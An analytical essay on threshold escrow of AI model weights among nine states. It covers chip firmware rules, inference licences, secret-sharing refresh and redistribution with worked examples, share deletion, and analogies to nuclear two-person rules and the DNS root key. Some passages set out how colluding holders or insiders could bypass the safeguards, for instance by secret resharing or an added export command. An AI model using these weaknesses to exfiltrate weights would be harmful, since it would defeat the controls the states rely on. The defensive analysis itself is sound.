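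Aarne and Petrie also suggest having chips prove remotely which firmware they are running, with a safeguard against returning to an older version. But a government could smuggle chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit, and then nobody could check their firmware. The safeguard also doesn't stop a state from delaying the update. A state that waits until everyone else has installed the new rules can break them for as long as its old version lasts.

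Their third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor. The processor would number or timestamp every signature and record what it had signed, so the approver couldn't produce two versions that were valid at the same time. Blockchain researchers have suggested something similar for Tendermint, a protocol in which computers called validators vote on the next entry in a shared ledger. Dishonest validators can split the ledger by sending different votes to different validators. *SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint designs, describes a proposal to give each validator a small trusted component that records its votes in an append-only log, with one slot for each step of the protocol. A validator then can't vote two ways at the same step. This lets the protocol tolerate dishonest validators with just under half of the voting power, instead of just under a third.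 With nine equal validators, it could tolerate four dishonest ones instead of two.

Aarne and Petrie leave the details of their version to further research. I expect the hardest problem to be that the signing device would probably be in the approver's own territory, under the control of the government it is meant to restrain. That government would have years to attack the device, and it could defeat the remedy from the start by copying the key before putting it in the device. The group would need to generate the keys inside the devices while representatives of the other holders watch.

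### Rules about future rules

An update can change how later updates work, so the next update can undo a promise written into today's rules. Dalrymple wants updates that irreversibly restrict what later ones can do, so that governments can credibly commit never to use the chips in certain ways. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, doubt that early versions could do this. It would require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, and a formal language precise enough to define concepts such as a backdoor. Any mistake in that layer would be permanent. Governments with the power to set the rules might also be unwilling to limit themselves.

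Aarne and Petrie give an example of a restriction that is hard to make precise: future rules must not favour or disadvantage particular states. An escrow group could start with a much simpler restriction, such as a release threshold that never falls below six, which a chip can check by comparing two numbers. But the permanent layer would also have to control the decryption key. Otherwise an update could leave the release threshold at six and add a differently named command that exports the weights with three approvals.

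A *ratchet* is a rule that lets other rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie describe one under which the rules can only become more permissive. It needs no special code, because if nobody forces owners to update, they will install only the updates that give them more options. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting it after a major AI incident. The chips would begin by blocking all large computations, and later updates would allow specific types that had proved safe. But governments couldn't add restrictions when they discovered new dangers, or make owners install security fixes.

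For the weights, a group would want a ratchet in the opposite direction, so that release could only become harder. But if the threshold reached nine and one holder then lost its signing key, the group could never authorise a release. Capping the threshold at seven would allow for two lost keys.

A *baseline ruleset* is a permanent minimum that a chip falls back to when its licence or rules expire. It would always allow small computations, and perhaps the use of particular models that governments had approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. States could accept losing a vote more easily if the worst outcome were the baseline. A group might not need extensions if most everyday uses could continue without them. Governments could even let any approver halt AI research by refusing to sign, while the chips that serve ordinary users kept running. But if the baseline had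 a flaw, nobody could force owners to install a repair.

### Granting, renewing and withdrawing inference access

An escrow group that shares a model through such chips has to set one approval threshold for granting access and another for renewing it. If granting takes more approvals than renewing, a new user faces close scrutiny but can then rely on the model. If renewing takes more, access is easy to get and easy to lose, which might suit a trial period. The renewal threshold determines how many holders can end access by refusing to renew it.

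If nine states had held Fable 5 on their own protected chips with a renewal quorum of five, a US refusal to renew would have had no effect unless four other holders had also refused. Even then, users would have kept the model until their licences expired.

The group can also guarantee a notice period by renewing early. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for *binding commitments*, in which a chip's owner accepts rules that it can't remove for a fixed time. Each owner would renew its commitment well before the old one ran out, so that the others would have warning if it intended to stop. An escrow group could issue three-month licences every month, so that members always had at least two months left. A member misusing the model would also keep its licence for those two months, so the length of the notice should depend on how much harm a user could do in that time.

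Another choice is whether to renew access for each member separately or for all of them together. With separate licences and a quorum of five, five holders can cut off one rival and keep their own access. Under a single licence that covers everyone, they would lose access too, so they are less likely to threaten a cutoff. Petrie and colleagues make a similar point that rules are harder to use against one actor because they are generally the same for everybody. The drawback is that the group can't stop one member's misuse without stopping everyone. A compromise would be a common licence that guarantees each member a modest allowance, with separate licences for anything above it. A modest allowance would also slow anyone trying to copy the model by collecting its outputs.

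Holders can also use licences to require new safeguards. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with, so holders can require a newer version when they renew access. A member that has not installed the required safety fix then loses access to the model at the next renewal. But if five holders can renew access, five can also keep accepting the old version, so the renewal quorum should not be able to lower the minimum version once the group has raised it.

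Dalrymple also describes access that the granter can't revoke. A state could run the model on its own hardware indefinitely but couldn't retrain it. In the formula, this is a renewal quorum of zero, so ending access would take ten refusals, which is impossible with nine holders. Aarne and Petrie think such sharing could help keep a balance of power, because a state that has fallen behind could use a rival's model without depending on the rival's goodwill. But Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its first deployment. A group that grants permanent access gives up its only way to respond, just as it does with a release, even though the weights stay encrypted. The quorum for permanent access should therefore be much closer to the one for release than to the one for a three-month licence.

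## Secret resharing: what re-keying, admission and deletion require

A chip that checks signatures can reject a change to its rules, but a key share is only a number. Unless a trusted device controls the share, its holder can copy it, delete it or split it into smaller pieces without permission. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed protocols that use these operations to replace a group's shares, members or threshold without rebuilding the key. The protocols do not specify who may start them, and they protect the key only if holders delete their old shares.

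### Refreshing the shares

Shamir advised groups to draw a new curve through the same secret often, but a dealer who draws it sees the secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how holders can replace the curve without a dealer. Each holder draws a random curve whose height at x = 0 is zero and sends every other holder that holder's point on it. Each holder then adds its points from all the curves, including its own, to its old share. The shares change, but the secret stays the same because the holders have added zero to it.

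In the earlier example modulo 11, three holders share the secret 4 on the line 4 + 3x, and any two can recover it. Suppose that the holders draw the lines 2x, 9x and 5x. These add up to 16x, which is 5x modulo 11, so the shares change as follows:

| Holder | Old share | Added (5x) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 12, which leaves 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20, which leaves 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 15, which leaves 4 | 6 |

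Holders 1 and 2 now calculate a slope of 9 − 1 = 8 and a secret of 1 − 8 = −7, which equals 4 modulo 11. But a thief who stole holder 1's old share, 7, and later steals holder 2's new share, 9, calculates a slope of 2 and the wrong secret, 5.

A thief therefore has to collect enough shares between two refreshes. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Weekly refreshes cut the thief's time from five years to one week. With a six-of-nine threshold, the thief would need six shares from the same week.

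A dishonest holder could corrupt the key during a refresh. If holder 3 dealt the line 1 + 5x instead of 5x, the new shares would yield 5 instead of 4, and the others might not notice until they tried to decrypt the weights. Holder 3 would know the answer was off by one and could demand payment for the correction. To prevent this, the protocol makes each holder publish its coefficients in a disguised form, as powers of a fixed number. The others can then check that the line passes through zero and that their own points lie on it, but they can't work out the line.

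Holders can also rebuild a share that one of them has lost. Suppose that holder 3 loses its new share, 6. Holders 1 and 2 choose a random line that is zero at x = 3, such as 6(x − 3), add its values at x = 1 and x = 2 to their own shares, and send holder 3 the results, 0 and 3. The line through these two points reaches 6 at x = 3, so holder 3 recovers its share. At x = 0 the line gives 8, which reveals nothing about the key. If holders 1 and 2 had sent their original shares, holder 3 could have computed the key.

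### Moving the key to a new group

A refresh doesn't change the threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, use the United Nations to show why this can be a problem. If an organisation decides by majority and its membership grows, its threshold has to grow too. In their solution, each old holder who takes part splits its own share among the new members, using the new threshold. Each new member then combines the pieces it receives into a new share.

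Suppose that holders 1 and 2, with the refreshed shares 1 and 9, hand the key to four new members, any three of whom should be able to recover it. Holder 1 splits its share with the curve 1 + 2x + x², and holder 2 uses 9 + 5x + 3x². From the old shares, the secret is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's (2·1 − 9 = −7, which equals 4). Each new member applies the same formula to its two pieces:

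| New member | Piece from holder 1 | Piece from holder 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2·4 − 6 = 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 2·9 − 9 = 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 2·5 − 7 = 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2·3 − 0 = 6 |

Any three of these shares yield the secret, 4. For example, the shares of members 1, 2 and 3 give 3·2 − 3·9 + 3 = −18, which equals 4 modulo 11. Nobody computed the secret during the handover.

Wong, Wang and Wing found a weakness in this method in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (2002). An old holder could split a false number instead of its real share, and because the pieces would be consistent with each other, the new members would accept them and end up with useless shares. To prevent this, the paper has the old holders also publish a disguised version of the key, which the new members use to check the pieces. A failed check shows that somebody cheated but not always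 who, so the new members try again with a different set of old holders. With nine holders, a threshold of five and four cheats, only one of the 126 possible sets of five is honest, so the group might fail as many as 125 times before it succeeds. Computers could make that many attempts, but probably not if governments had to approve each one by hand.

An attacker can also exploit the handover. The Hacking Distributed blog post *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes a committee of five in which any three shares reveal the secret. An attacker who controls two members of the old committee and two of the new one can end up with three shares. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol that prevents this by temporarily raising the threshold. The committees switch to a new set of shares, five of which are needed to reveal the secret, refresh them, and then return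 to a threshold of three.

All these protocols give weaker guarantees for six-of-nine escrow. Herzberg et al. and Maram et al. assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the holders, which means at most four of nine. Wong et al. recommend a threshold of no more than (*n* + 1)/2, which is five for nine holders, so that the key survives even if the number of corrupt holders is one short of enough to steal it. At six of nine, five corrupt holders can't steal the key, but the four honest holders can't reshare it without them. Resharing still works if six holders cooperate, so any four can prevent it.

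Maram and colleagues treat the choice of committee members as outside the scope of their protocol and assume that members agree on any change of threshold by other means. An escrow treaty would have to set the rules for both.

### Deleting old shares

After the handover in the example, the new members need three shares to recover the secret. But holders 1, 2 and 3 may still have their old shares of 1, 9 and 6, and any two of these are enough to recover the secret, 4. Until the old holders delete them, the effective threshold is two.

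The protocols of Herzberg et al. and of Desmedt and Jajodia therefore require holders to erase their old shares. Others can watch a holder erase a file but can't confirm that no copy exists. A 256-bit share has at most 78 decimal digits, so a holder could copy it onto a slip of paper.

Desmedt and Jajodia show that not every holder has to erase their old share, as long as enough do that the remaining shares fall short of the old threshold. With a six-of-nine threshold, four honest deletions are enough, because at most five old shares can remain. Wong and colleagues prove that an attacker who is one share short in both the old set and the new set can't reconstruct the secret by combining them. But each re-keying creates another complete set of shares that can reconstruct the same key. If a group has re-keyed ten times, any six holders who kept their shares from the same one of the eleven sets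 can decrypt the weights.

Expulsion depends on deletion in the same way. The other holders can expel a member by leaving it out of a refresh, after which its share doesn't combine with their new shares. Suppose eight holders expel the ninth and keep a threshold of six. If five of the eight have kept their old shares, they can decrypt the weights with the expelled member's help, even though decryption is supposed to require six current members. The expulsion works if at least four of the eight deleted their old shares.

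Six holders can expel at most three others, because resharing needs six old shares. If they expel three and keep the threshold at six, each remaining member can block a release alone, and losing one share makes the key unrecoverable. If they restore the two-thirds rule, the threshold drops to four, so six holders can use an expulsion to let four members release the weights.

### New shares or a new key

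A group that suspects a theft can issue new shares of the same key, or it can choose a new key and encrypt the weights again. Both kinds of re-keying give the holders new shares, but they protect against different losses:

| What somebody has kept | New shares of the same key | New key and re-encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five old shares or fewer | Cannot read anything | Cannot read anything |
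| Six old shares, or the old key itself | Can read every encrypted copy | Can read only copies encrypted under the old key |
| The decrypted weights | Keeps them | Keeps them |

A new key gives more protection, but only to copies that the group encrypts afterwards. An intruder who has both the old key and an old encrypted file can read the weights whatever the group does next. To prevent this, the group would have to find and delete every old file before an intruder obtains one, which is difficult if members keep copies in several countries.

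Cryptocurrency owners can avoid this problem by moving their coins to a new secret, after which the old one controls nothing. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, proposes a system in which custodians hold separate pieces of a credential and can revoke access by destroying one. Wang notes that this blocks only future use, and only if nobody kept a copy of the piece. Anyone who has already obtained the underlying secret keeps control until the owner moves the assets. Weights can't be moved in this sense, because re-encrypting one copy leaves the others unchanged.

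Changing the key also creates a risk that refreshing shares avoids, because somebody normally has to decrypt the weights before encrypting them again. To do this, six holders must rebuild the old key or send their shares to an enclave that does. The group could instead add a second layer of encryption without decrypting anything, but the holders would then have to look after shares of two keys, and anyone with the old key could still read any copy that lacked the second layer.

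The group can therefore never be entirely certain that an expulsion has worked for a model the escrow already holds. Later models are easier to protect, because the group can encrypt each one under a new key and give the expelled state no share of that key.

### Six holders can reshare in secret

The method for rebuilding a lost share can also create a new one. In the refreshed example, the line 4 + 8x equals 36 at x = 4, which is 3 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 can use the recovery protocol to give an outsider this share. Holder 3 would have no way of noticing, because its own share would still be 6 and still work.

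In a 2010 cryptography mailing list thread, *Is this the first ever practically-deployed use of a threshold scheme?*, one contributor pointed out that holders can reshare a secret remotely and without interacting with each other. The same contributor noted that if somebody publishes one share, resharing needs one holder fewer. With a six-of-nine threshold, a single leaked share would therefore let any five of the other holders reshare or decrypt until the group refreshed its shares.

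Any six of the nine holders can also use Desmedt and Jajodia's method to set up a second group with whatever members and threshold they like. A treaty may require eight approvals to admit a member and all nine to re-key, but without trusted devices these rules depend on the holders keeping their word. Six holders who break them gain no new power, since they could already decrypt the weights directly. But six governments might create a reserve group that needs only three approvals, perhaps as insurance against a cyberattack, and their successors might regret it and have no way to find or cancel the extra shares.

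Secure hardware can enforce the rules as long as nobody breaks into it. Oasis' *ADR 0023* (2025), a design proposal from a blockchain project, keeps CHURP shares inside secure enclaves. A signed policy lists which enclaves may hand over shares, which may join the next committee and which may ask for keys. An enclave refuses requests from any program that isn't on the list. The message that updates an existing committee's settings has no field for the threshold, so that message cannot be used to lower it. But the message can replace the policy, and anyone who can sign a new policy could list a program that copies the shares out.

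The number of signatures required on such orders matters because a device can weaken the key as well as protect it. If all nine devices obeyed a re-keying order signed by five holders, those five could use them to move the key to a one-member group with a threshold of one. Without the devices, they would need a sixth holder's help. The other four could stop them only by taking all their devices offline in time, because the five already have five shares and need just one more.

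The devices could accept a refresh order with fewer than six approvals if it kept the same holders and the same threshold, since they can check both. An order that changed either one would need at least as many approvals as a release.

### Admitting allies

A group that adds members often keeps its threshold at a fixed fraction, such as two thirds. This slows down a minority that wants to gain control by admitting allies, but it doesn't stop it. Suppose that a release takes two thirds of the members while an admission takes a bare majority, which is five of nine. If the five who want a release admit states that agree with them, the numbers change as follows:

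| Allies admitted | Members | Two-thirds threshold | The five and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

After three admissions, the five can release the weights. The other four could block a release when there were nine members, but blocking now takes five.

In general, if *a* of the *n* members want a release and admit *k* allies, they reach two thirds when *a* + *k* is at least two thirds of *n* + *k*. Solving for *k* gives:

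allies needed = 2*n* − 3*a*

If five of nine members could admit new states, they would need three allies to reach a two-thirds threshold, making eight of twelve. If four could admit states, they would need six allies. Six members already meet the threshold, so requiring six approvals for admission stops a smaller group from reaching it by admitting allies. If the threshold stays at six as the group grows, five members need only one ally.

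These figures hold when a program or a treaty body counts the votes. When the limit is cryptographic, the five also need a sixth holder, or devices that act on five holders' approval. But a sixth holder might agree to an admission even if it would never agree to a release. If it helps turn a six-of-nine key into an eight-of-twelve key, the five and their three allies can then decrypt without it. Until four of the original nine delete their old shares, any six who still have theirs can also decrypt under the old threshold.

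Another way to protect the minority is to raise the threshold by one for every new member, to seven of ten, eight of eleven and nine of twelve. The five and their allies then always remain one share short, and four members can always block a release. The drawback is that four members can still destroy the key as the group grows. In a group of thirty with a threshold of twenty-seven, losing four shares would make the key unrecoverable.

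### Why four holders can destroy the key

Any group large enough to block a release can also destroy the key by erasing its shares. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, *k* + 1 shares reveal the secret and the loss of *n* − *k* shares destroys it, so the two numbers add up to *n* + 1. For nine holders the options are:

| Holders needed to release | Holders needed to destroy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
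| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |

The rule behind this also covers unequal shares. If everyone outside a group of holders erases their shares, they destroy the key if and only if the group can't rebuild it from its own shares. So for any division of the holders into two camps, either the first camp can release the weights or the second can destroy them, but not both. This is why the United States could destroy the key to Forethought's project if it held key shares in proportion to its equity.

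A treaty rule about destruction can't change these numbers, even if it sets a lower threshold. If the treaty required only two approvals, the two holders who approved still couldn't destroy the key by erasing their own shares, because the other seven could rebuild it. The two would have to persuade at least two others to erase theirs.

The group also cannot easily prove that a destruction has succeeded. It is enough for four of the nine holders to really delete their shares, but nobody can tell whether four have. If the group votes to destroy the escrow, it should therefore ask all nine to delete their shares. Even that would not remove any copy of the key or weights made earlier.

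Accidental loss of shares is easier to deal with than deliberate destruction. Maram and colleagues cite an estimate that about four million bitcoin are permanently inaccessible because people lost their keys. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, the holders compare records of everyone's shares at the start of each period and rebuild any that are missing or wrong. The key is then lost only if four shares disappear in the same period, so gradual losses over many years don't destroy it. If a single holder sabotages its share, the other eight can give its replacement a new one. But if four governments erase their shares at the same time, the remaining five are too few to rebuild anything.

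### What it costs to prevent destruction

The simplest precaution is for every holder to back up its own share. This protects against fires and failed disks, but a government that wants to destroy its share can destroy the backup too. Backups also make re-keying less reliable, because each holder then has at least two copies of its old share to erase.

A backup held by someone else would prevent deliberate destruction, but it adds another way to release the weights. If one neutral body held the whole key, nine hostile governments couldn't destroy it, but that body could decrypt the weights alone. A less extreme option is to split the same key again among nine other institutions, such as national courts, also with a threshold of six. Destroying the key would then take four deletions in each group, or eight altogether. But six courts could release the weights without any of the governments,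 and a thief could attack whichever group had weaker security. If the governments controlled their own courts, the second group would add little protection, because four governments could delete enough shares in both groups to destroy the key.

Devices that refuse to delete a share without eight signatures would stop a holder from erasing it with a command, but not from destroying the device. A tamper-proof enclosure like the one proposed for AI chips makes it easier to destroy the share, because it wipes its secrets when it detects a break-in. An enclosure that didn't wipe them would make sabotage harder but theft easier. The group could keep each state's device on another member's territory, but then any four host countries could destroy the key instead.

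Devices must also delete their old shares when the group re-keys, so whoever controls re-keying can destroy the key. If five holders can order a re-keying, they can move the key to a new group whose members have no working devices, and the old devices will erase their shares. Requiring eight signatures for destruction has no effect unless re-keying to a new group also requires eight.

The remaining option is a lower release threshold. At five of nine, release and destruction each take five holders, the threshold that Wong and colleagues' rule gives for a group of this size. The protocols for refreshing and handing over shares also work as designed at five, since they can then tolerate four corrupt holders. However, releasing the weights then takes one fewer government or one fewer stolen share. A release is permanent, whereas the model may survive the destruction of the escrow if its developer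 has another copy. Lowering the threshold is therefore hard to justify unless the escrow holds the last copy or its members worry more about losing access than about a leak.

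## Missile crews and the internet's root key: separate rules for using, stopping and replacing

The US Air Force and the operators of the internet's domain name system both guard something no single person should control, and both use different rules for different actions. Launching a Minuteman missile takes votes from two crews, and several crews can override one that tries to block a launch. Using the internet's root key takes three of seven trusted outsiders, and restoring it from a backup takes five of a different seven. Some of these rules would suit escrowed weights. Others would not, because they rely on the operators being able to replace a stolen signing key, and nobody can recall stolen weights.

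### The two-person rule

The two-person rule, which the US military calls the Two-Person Concept, forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon. President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* summarises the version issued on 23 April 2013. The rule is meant to stop a lone person from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. Units designate "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. The US Air Force requires both to have a reliability certificate and nuclear safety training, to know the task's safety requirements, and to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step promptly.

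The second person is useful because they are required to detect mistakes. An officer who watches a technician replace a circuit board, without knowing which board belongs there, can't tell whether it is the right one. Approvals for escrowed weights could fail in the same way. If six governments sign an update to an enclave's code because one contractor told them it was safe, only the contractor has examined the update.

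The rule covers access as well as use because someone alone with a weapon could tamper with it and leave another person to set it off later. An archived Department of Defense manual does not count a person near a weapon as having access if a guard or escort accompanies the person or the weapon, so access here means an unwatched opportunity to act. The department also bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about defeating a weapon's safeguards, from two-person teams that may give access to a weapon under its rules.

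An escrow group would need a similar rule for the machines that handle the key. A technician alone with a server could install a program that copies the weights, then wait for the holders to approve an ordinary session. That would let one person release the weights, whatever threshold the treaty required. The people who know the enclave's weaknesses best, such as its designers, should also not maintain it.

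Two people can be present without both watching. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reported that in 2013, launch officers at two bases left the blast doors of their control centres open while one of each pair slept. The rules let one officer nap on duty, but only with the door closed. The Air Force also allows exceptions to the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but war exercises don't count as emergencies.

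### Launching a missile and stopping a launch

The US Air Force keeps Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos and controls them from separate launch control centres, each with a crew of two. Wiese describes the launch procedure in *The myth of the big red button*. A code first enables the missile, which an officer compares to cocking a pistol. Both crew members then turn a key and a set of switches at the same moment, which sends one launch vote. A launch requires votes from two separate crews.

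The switches at Delta One, a former launch centre, were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service, so one person could not turn both keys. The second vote could come from another launch centre or an airborne command centre. The crew at each centre had to verify the launch message before opening the small safe that held the keys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

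The president decides whether to launch, and the missile crews confirm that the order is real and carry it out. The Air Force screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered. A state in an escrow group, by contrast, is supposed to refuse a release it thinks is a bad idea. The Minuteman rule is therefore a better model for the officials who carry out the group's decision than for the governments that make it.

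Wiese also explains how the Air Force deals with a centre that tries to stop a launch. The Air Force wants missiles to launch if and only if the president orders it. It requires two crews for a launch so that one rogue crew can't start a war, and it lets several centres override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch so that a rogue crew can't disarm the missiles. If all the crews were compromised, the Air Force could launch from an aircraft by radio, provided the missiles were in a mode that accepted its signal.

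A missile launch cannot be undone, but the Air Force does not treat a single crew's objection as final, because it also regards failing to launch on a valid order as a disaster. If one centre's objection were final, an enemy who infiltrated that centre could neutralise the missiles under its control. A group setting the threshold for stopping an action therefore has to consider what happens if someone stops it wrongly, as well as whether the action can be undone.

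### When a start order and a stop order conflict

Holders can stop an action by refusing to approve it, or they can have a separate power to order it stopped. The blocking number measures only refusals. Suppose that *m* of *n* holders can start an action and *s* can order it to stop. Two separate camps can each reach their own quorum whenever:

*m* + *s* ≤ *n*

If five of nine holders can authorise inference access and two can order it to stop, five may vote to continue while two others vote to stop, so the group needs a rule about which order prevails. If the stop order prevails, two holders can end access, although it would take five to end it by refusing authorisation. If the five can override the two, the stop order only causes a delay.

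The conflict disappears once the stopping quorum is as large as the blocking number. A lower stopping threshold gives a minority extra power, so a group should choose one only where a mistaken stop would do little harm.

Mistakenly stopping a release does little harm, because supporters can ask again. Mistakenly stopping inference access can do a lot of harm if hospitals or security agencies depend on the model. The same would be true of a mistaken stop using Forethought's kill switches if one founder could use them.

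A compromise is to let a small number of holders pause access. The pause would end after a few days unless a majority extended it. Repeat pauses would need a limit. Otherwise, if two holders could order a three-day pause, they could order a new one every third day and cut off access permanently.

### Applying the two-person rule to weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how AI companies could prevent the theft of model weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

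RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly all of the expense of building a model. It cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Apart from computing power, the thief would need only the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

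RAND also observed that most work with weights doesn't require reading the whole file. Staff can use interfaces designed to resist copying, which RAND discusses under the third of its five security levels. A company could let one researcher query or test a model through the interface but require a second person for anything that exposed the file itself, including repairs to the interface. If one person could make repairs alone, an engineer could add an export command and copy the weights through it.

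The same division would let an escrow group's members use the model often without each use creating an opportunity to copy it. But when a company requires two people to approve an action, both usually work for that company, so the rule guards against a rogue employee but not against a decision by the company or by a government that can compel it. A group of states also has to require approvals from different governments.

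### Who can use the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file that records who runs .org, .jp and the other top-level domains. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, lets software check that nobody has altered an answer on the way. The root zone holds a signed record identifying .org's key, and the .org zone holds a signed record identifying example.org's key. Validating resolvers check this chain, starting from a single public key they are set up to trust.

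The private half of that key is the root key signing key, or KSK. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet naming coordinator ICANN, keeps it under the rules in PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). The KSK signs only keys. The US company Verisign signs the root zone itself with a second key, the zone signing key. PTI therefore needs the KSK only about four times a year, each time to sign the keys that Verisign will use over the following three months.

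PTI keeps the KSK inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the quorums. (IANA is the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, whose functions PTI performs.) Different people control the room, the safes, the devices and the backups:

| Step | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
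| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Open the two safes for the devices and their cards | One of two controllers for each safe |
| Activate a device | Three of seven crypto officers |
| Rebuild the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

The first three rows add up to at least seven people. The crypto officers and share holders are volunteers from the internet community, and none may work for PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Nobody may hold two of these roles.

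Each crypto officer takes home a physical key to a safe deposit box inside PTI's secure room, and the box holds a smart card that helps to activate the device. Recovery key share holders keep their cards at home, in tamper-evident bags in different parts of the world. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that they normally only have to send yearly proof that they still have the card and visit about every five years so that PTI can test or replace it.

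The share holders' cards are useless without the encrypted copies of the KSK, which PTI keeps in its own facilities. Getting to those copies takes an administrator, a witness and a safe controller, which makes eight people including the five share holders. An escrow group could use the same separation, so that six states with key shares would still need the staff of a storage site to give them the encrypted weights. But the site's host country could refuse to let them in, and escrow is meant to avoid that kind of dependence.

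### A signing ceremony

At a ceremony, the administrator and the witness enter the safe room, and the controllers open the safes. The officers unlock their boxes and insert their cards into the device one at a time, each entering a PIN if the device asks for one. The device signs the next quarter's keys. At least three officers must stay in the room while the device is active, and the session has to end if fewer remain.

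IANA publishes the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card, so the protection comes from the cards and the building. An insider who could get into the safes and force open three boxes would not need the officers. Video recording, independent audits and four tiers of physical barriers are meant to prevent or expose this.

Three officers can deactivate the key with their cards, preferably cards that nobody used to activate it. Switching off the system also works. A very low stopping threshold causes little trouble here because deactivating the key doesn't stop the DNS. Resolvers keep using signatures from earlier ceremonies, and Verisign should have at least 33 days' worth when a ceremony begins. PTI can repeat an interrupted ceremony. An escrow group would have the same margin if it renewed access licences early.

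Time limits on the signatures also restrict what three officers can authorize. No signature may be valid for longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. Three approvals therefore allow a service to run for a limited time, much like a short licence for inference access.

The quorum of crypto officers protects the KSK, but someone could sign a false root zone without them by misusing Verisign's zone signing key. Verisign has its own multi-person controls for that key, and PTI forbids anyone to hold a role in both systems. The effective threshold for forging the root zone is still the lower of the two systems' thresholds. Six-of-nine control over a model's master key could be bypassed in the same way if the key unlocked a working copy that three technicians could export.

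### How much protection a quorum gives

PTI chose these combinations of people to keep the chance that a dishonest group could act below one in a million, assuming each person has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest. Most of that protection comes from combining roles. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. Also requiring a dishonest controller for each safe, a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness lowers it to about 1 in 11 million, if only one administrator and one witness could take part. The chance that at least five of seven share holders are dishonest is about 1 in 166,000, without counting the staff they would also need.

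Nine key holders with a threshold of six would do well by the same calculation. The chance that at least six are dishonest is about 1 in 870,000. The chance that at least four are dishonest, enough to destroy the key, is about 1 in 1,600.

But the calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's, which is not true of governments. Suppose that the Five Eyes countries among Forethought's nine founders always acted together and had a 5 percent chance, as a bloc, of wanting an improper release. They would need one of the other four founders to join them. If each of those four had its own 5 percent chance of wanting the release, the probability of an improper release would rise to about 1 in 110. An escrow group should therefore consider which members are likely to vote together before relying on the number of approvals.

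### Separate credentials for separate functions

The root key's operators set different thresholds for different functions by splitting a separate secret for each. One set of cards activates the device, and another rebuilds the key that protects its backups. On Thales Luna devices, one of the two makes PTI uses, the key that protects backups is called the domain key, and it also lets staff transfer keys securely from one device to another. Rebuilding it takes five people, compared with three to use the signing key inside its device.

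This resembles the difference between inference access and release. A group could split one credential, with a threshold of five, that lets an enclave answer queries, and another, with a threshold of six or more, that allows the weights to be moved out. Both would still be policy thresholds, which someone who breaks into the enclave could ignore.

The two groups are also less separate than the five-of-seven figure suggests, because according to PTI, either five of seven crypto officers or five share holders can rebuild the domain key. Two quorums provide less separation if the same people can meet both. In an escrow group, the same nine governments would probably hold every credential, so most of the protection would have to come from the higher threshold.

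Keeping working copies in devices also changes the destruction threshold. If three share holders destroy their cards, nobody can rebuild the backup key, but the KSK still works in the devices at two sites. IANA can then issue new cards, as it did in April 2024. Nine states could likewise keep their key in several devices, but someone might then steal it from any of them.

IANA's policy sets no separate quorum for destroying a key. Staff destroy an old key at a ceremony, using the device's erase function and other means. A group whose enclaves hold the weights would probably want a separate credential for erasing the weights.

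### Replacing and deleting the root key

PTI can replace officers without changing the key. A retiring officer hands over to a successor at a final ceremony, and IANA has replaced officers many times. The officers' cards never leave the building, so a former officer does not keep one. A rule that all shares must stay in one building would similarly remove much of the problem of undeleted shares, but only if member states trusted that building.

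Replacing the KSK takes much longer, because resolvers around the world have to trust the new key before the old one stops signing. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives most of the timetable for the replacement that reached its main step this month, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* gives the date for deletion:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Generate the new key | 26 April 2024 |
| Publish it alongside the old key | 11 January 2025 |
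| Sign with the new key only | 11 October 2026 |
| Mark the old key as revoked | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| Remove the old key from the root zone | 22 March 2027 (planned) |
| Delete the old private key | 29 April 2027 (planned) |

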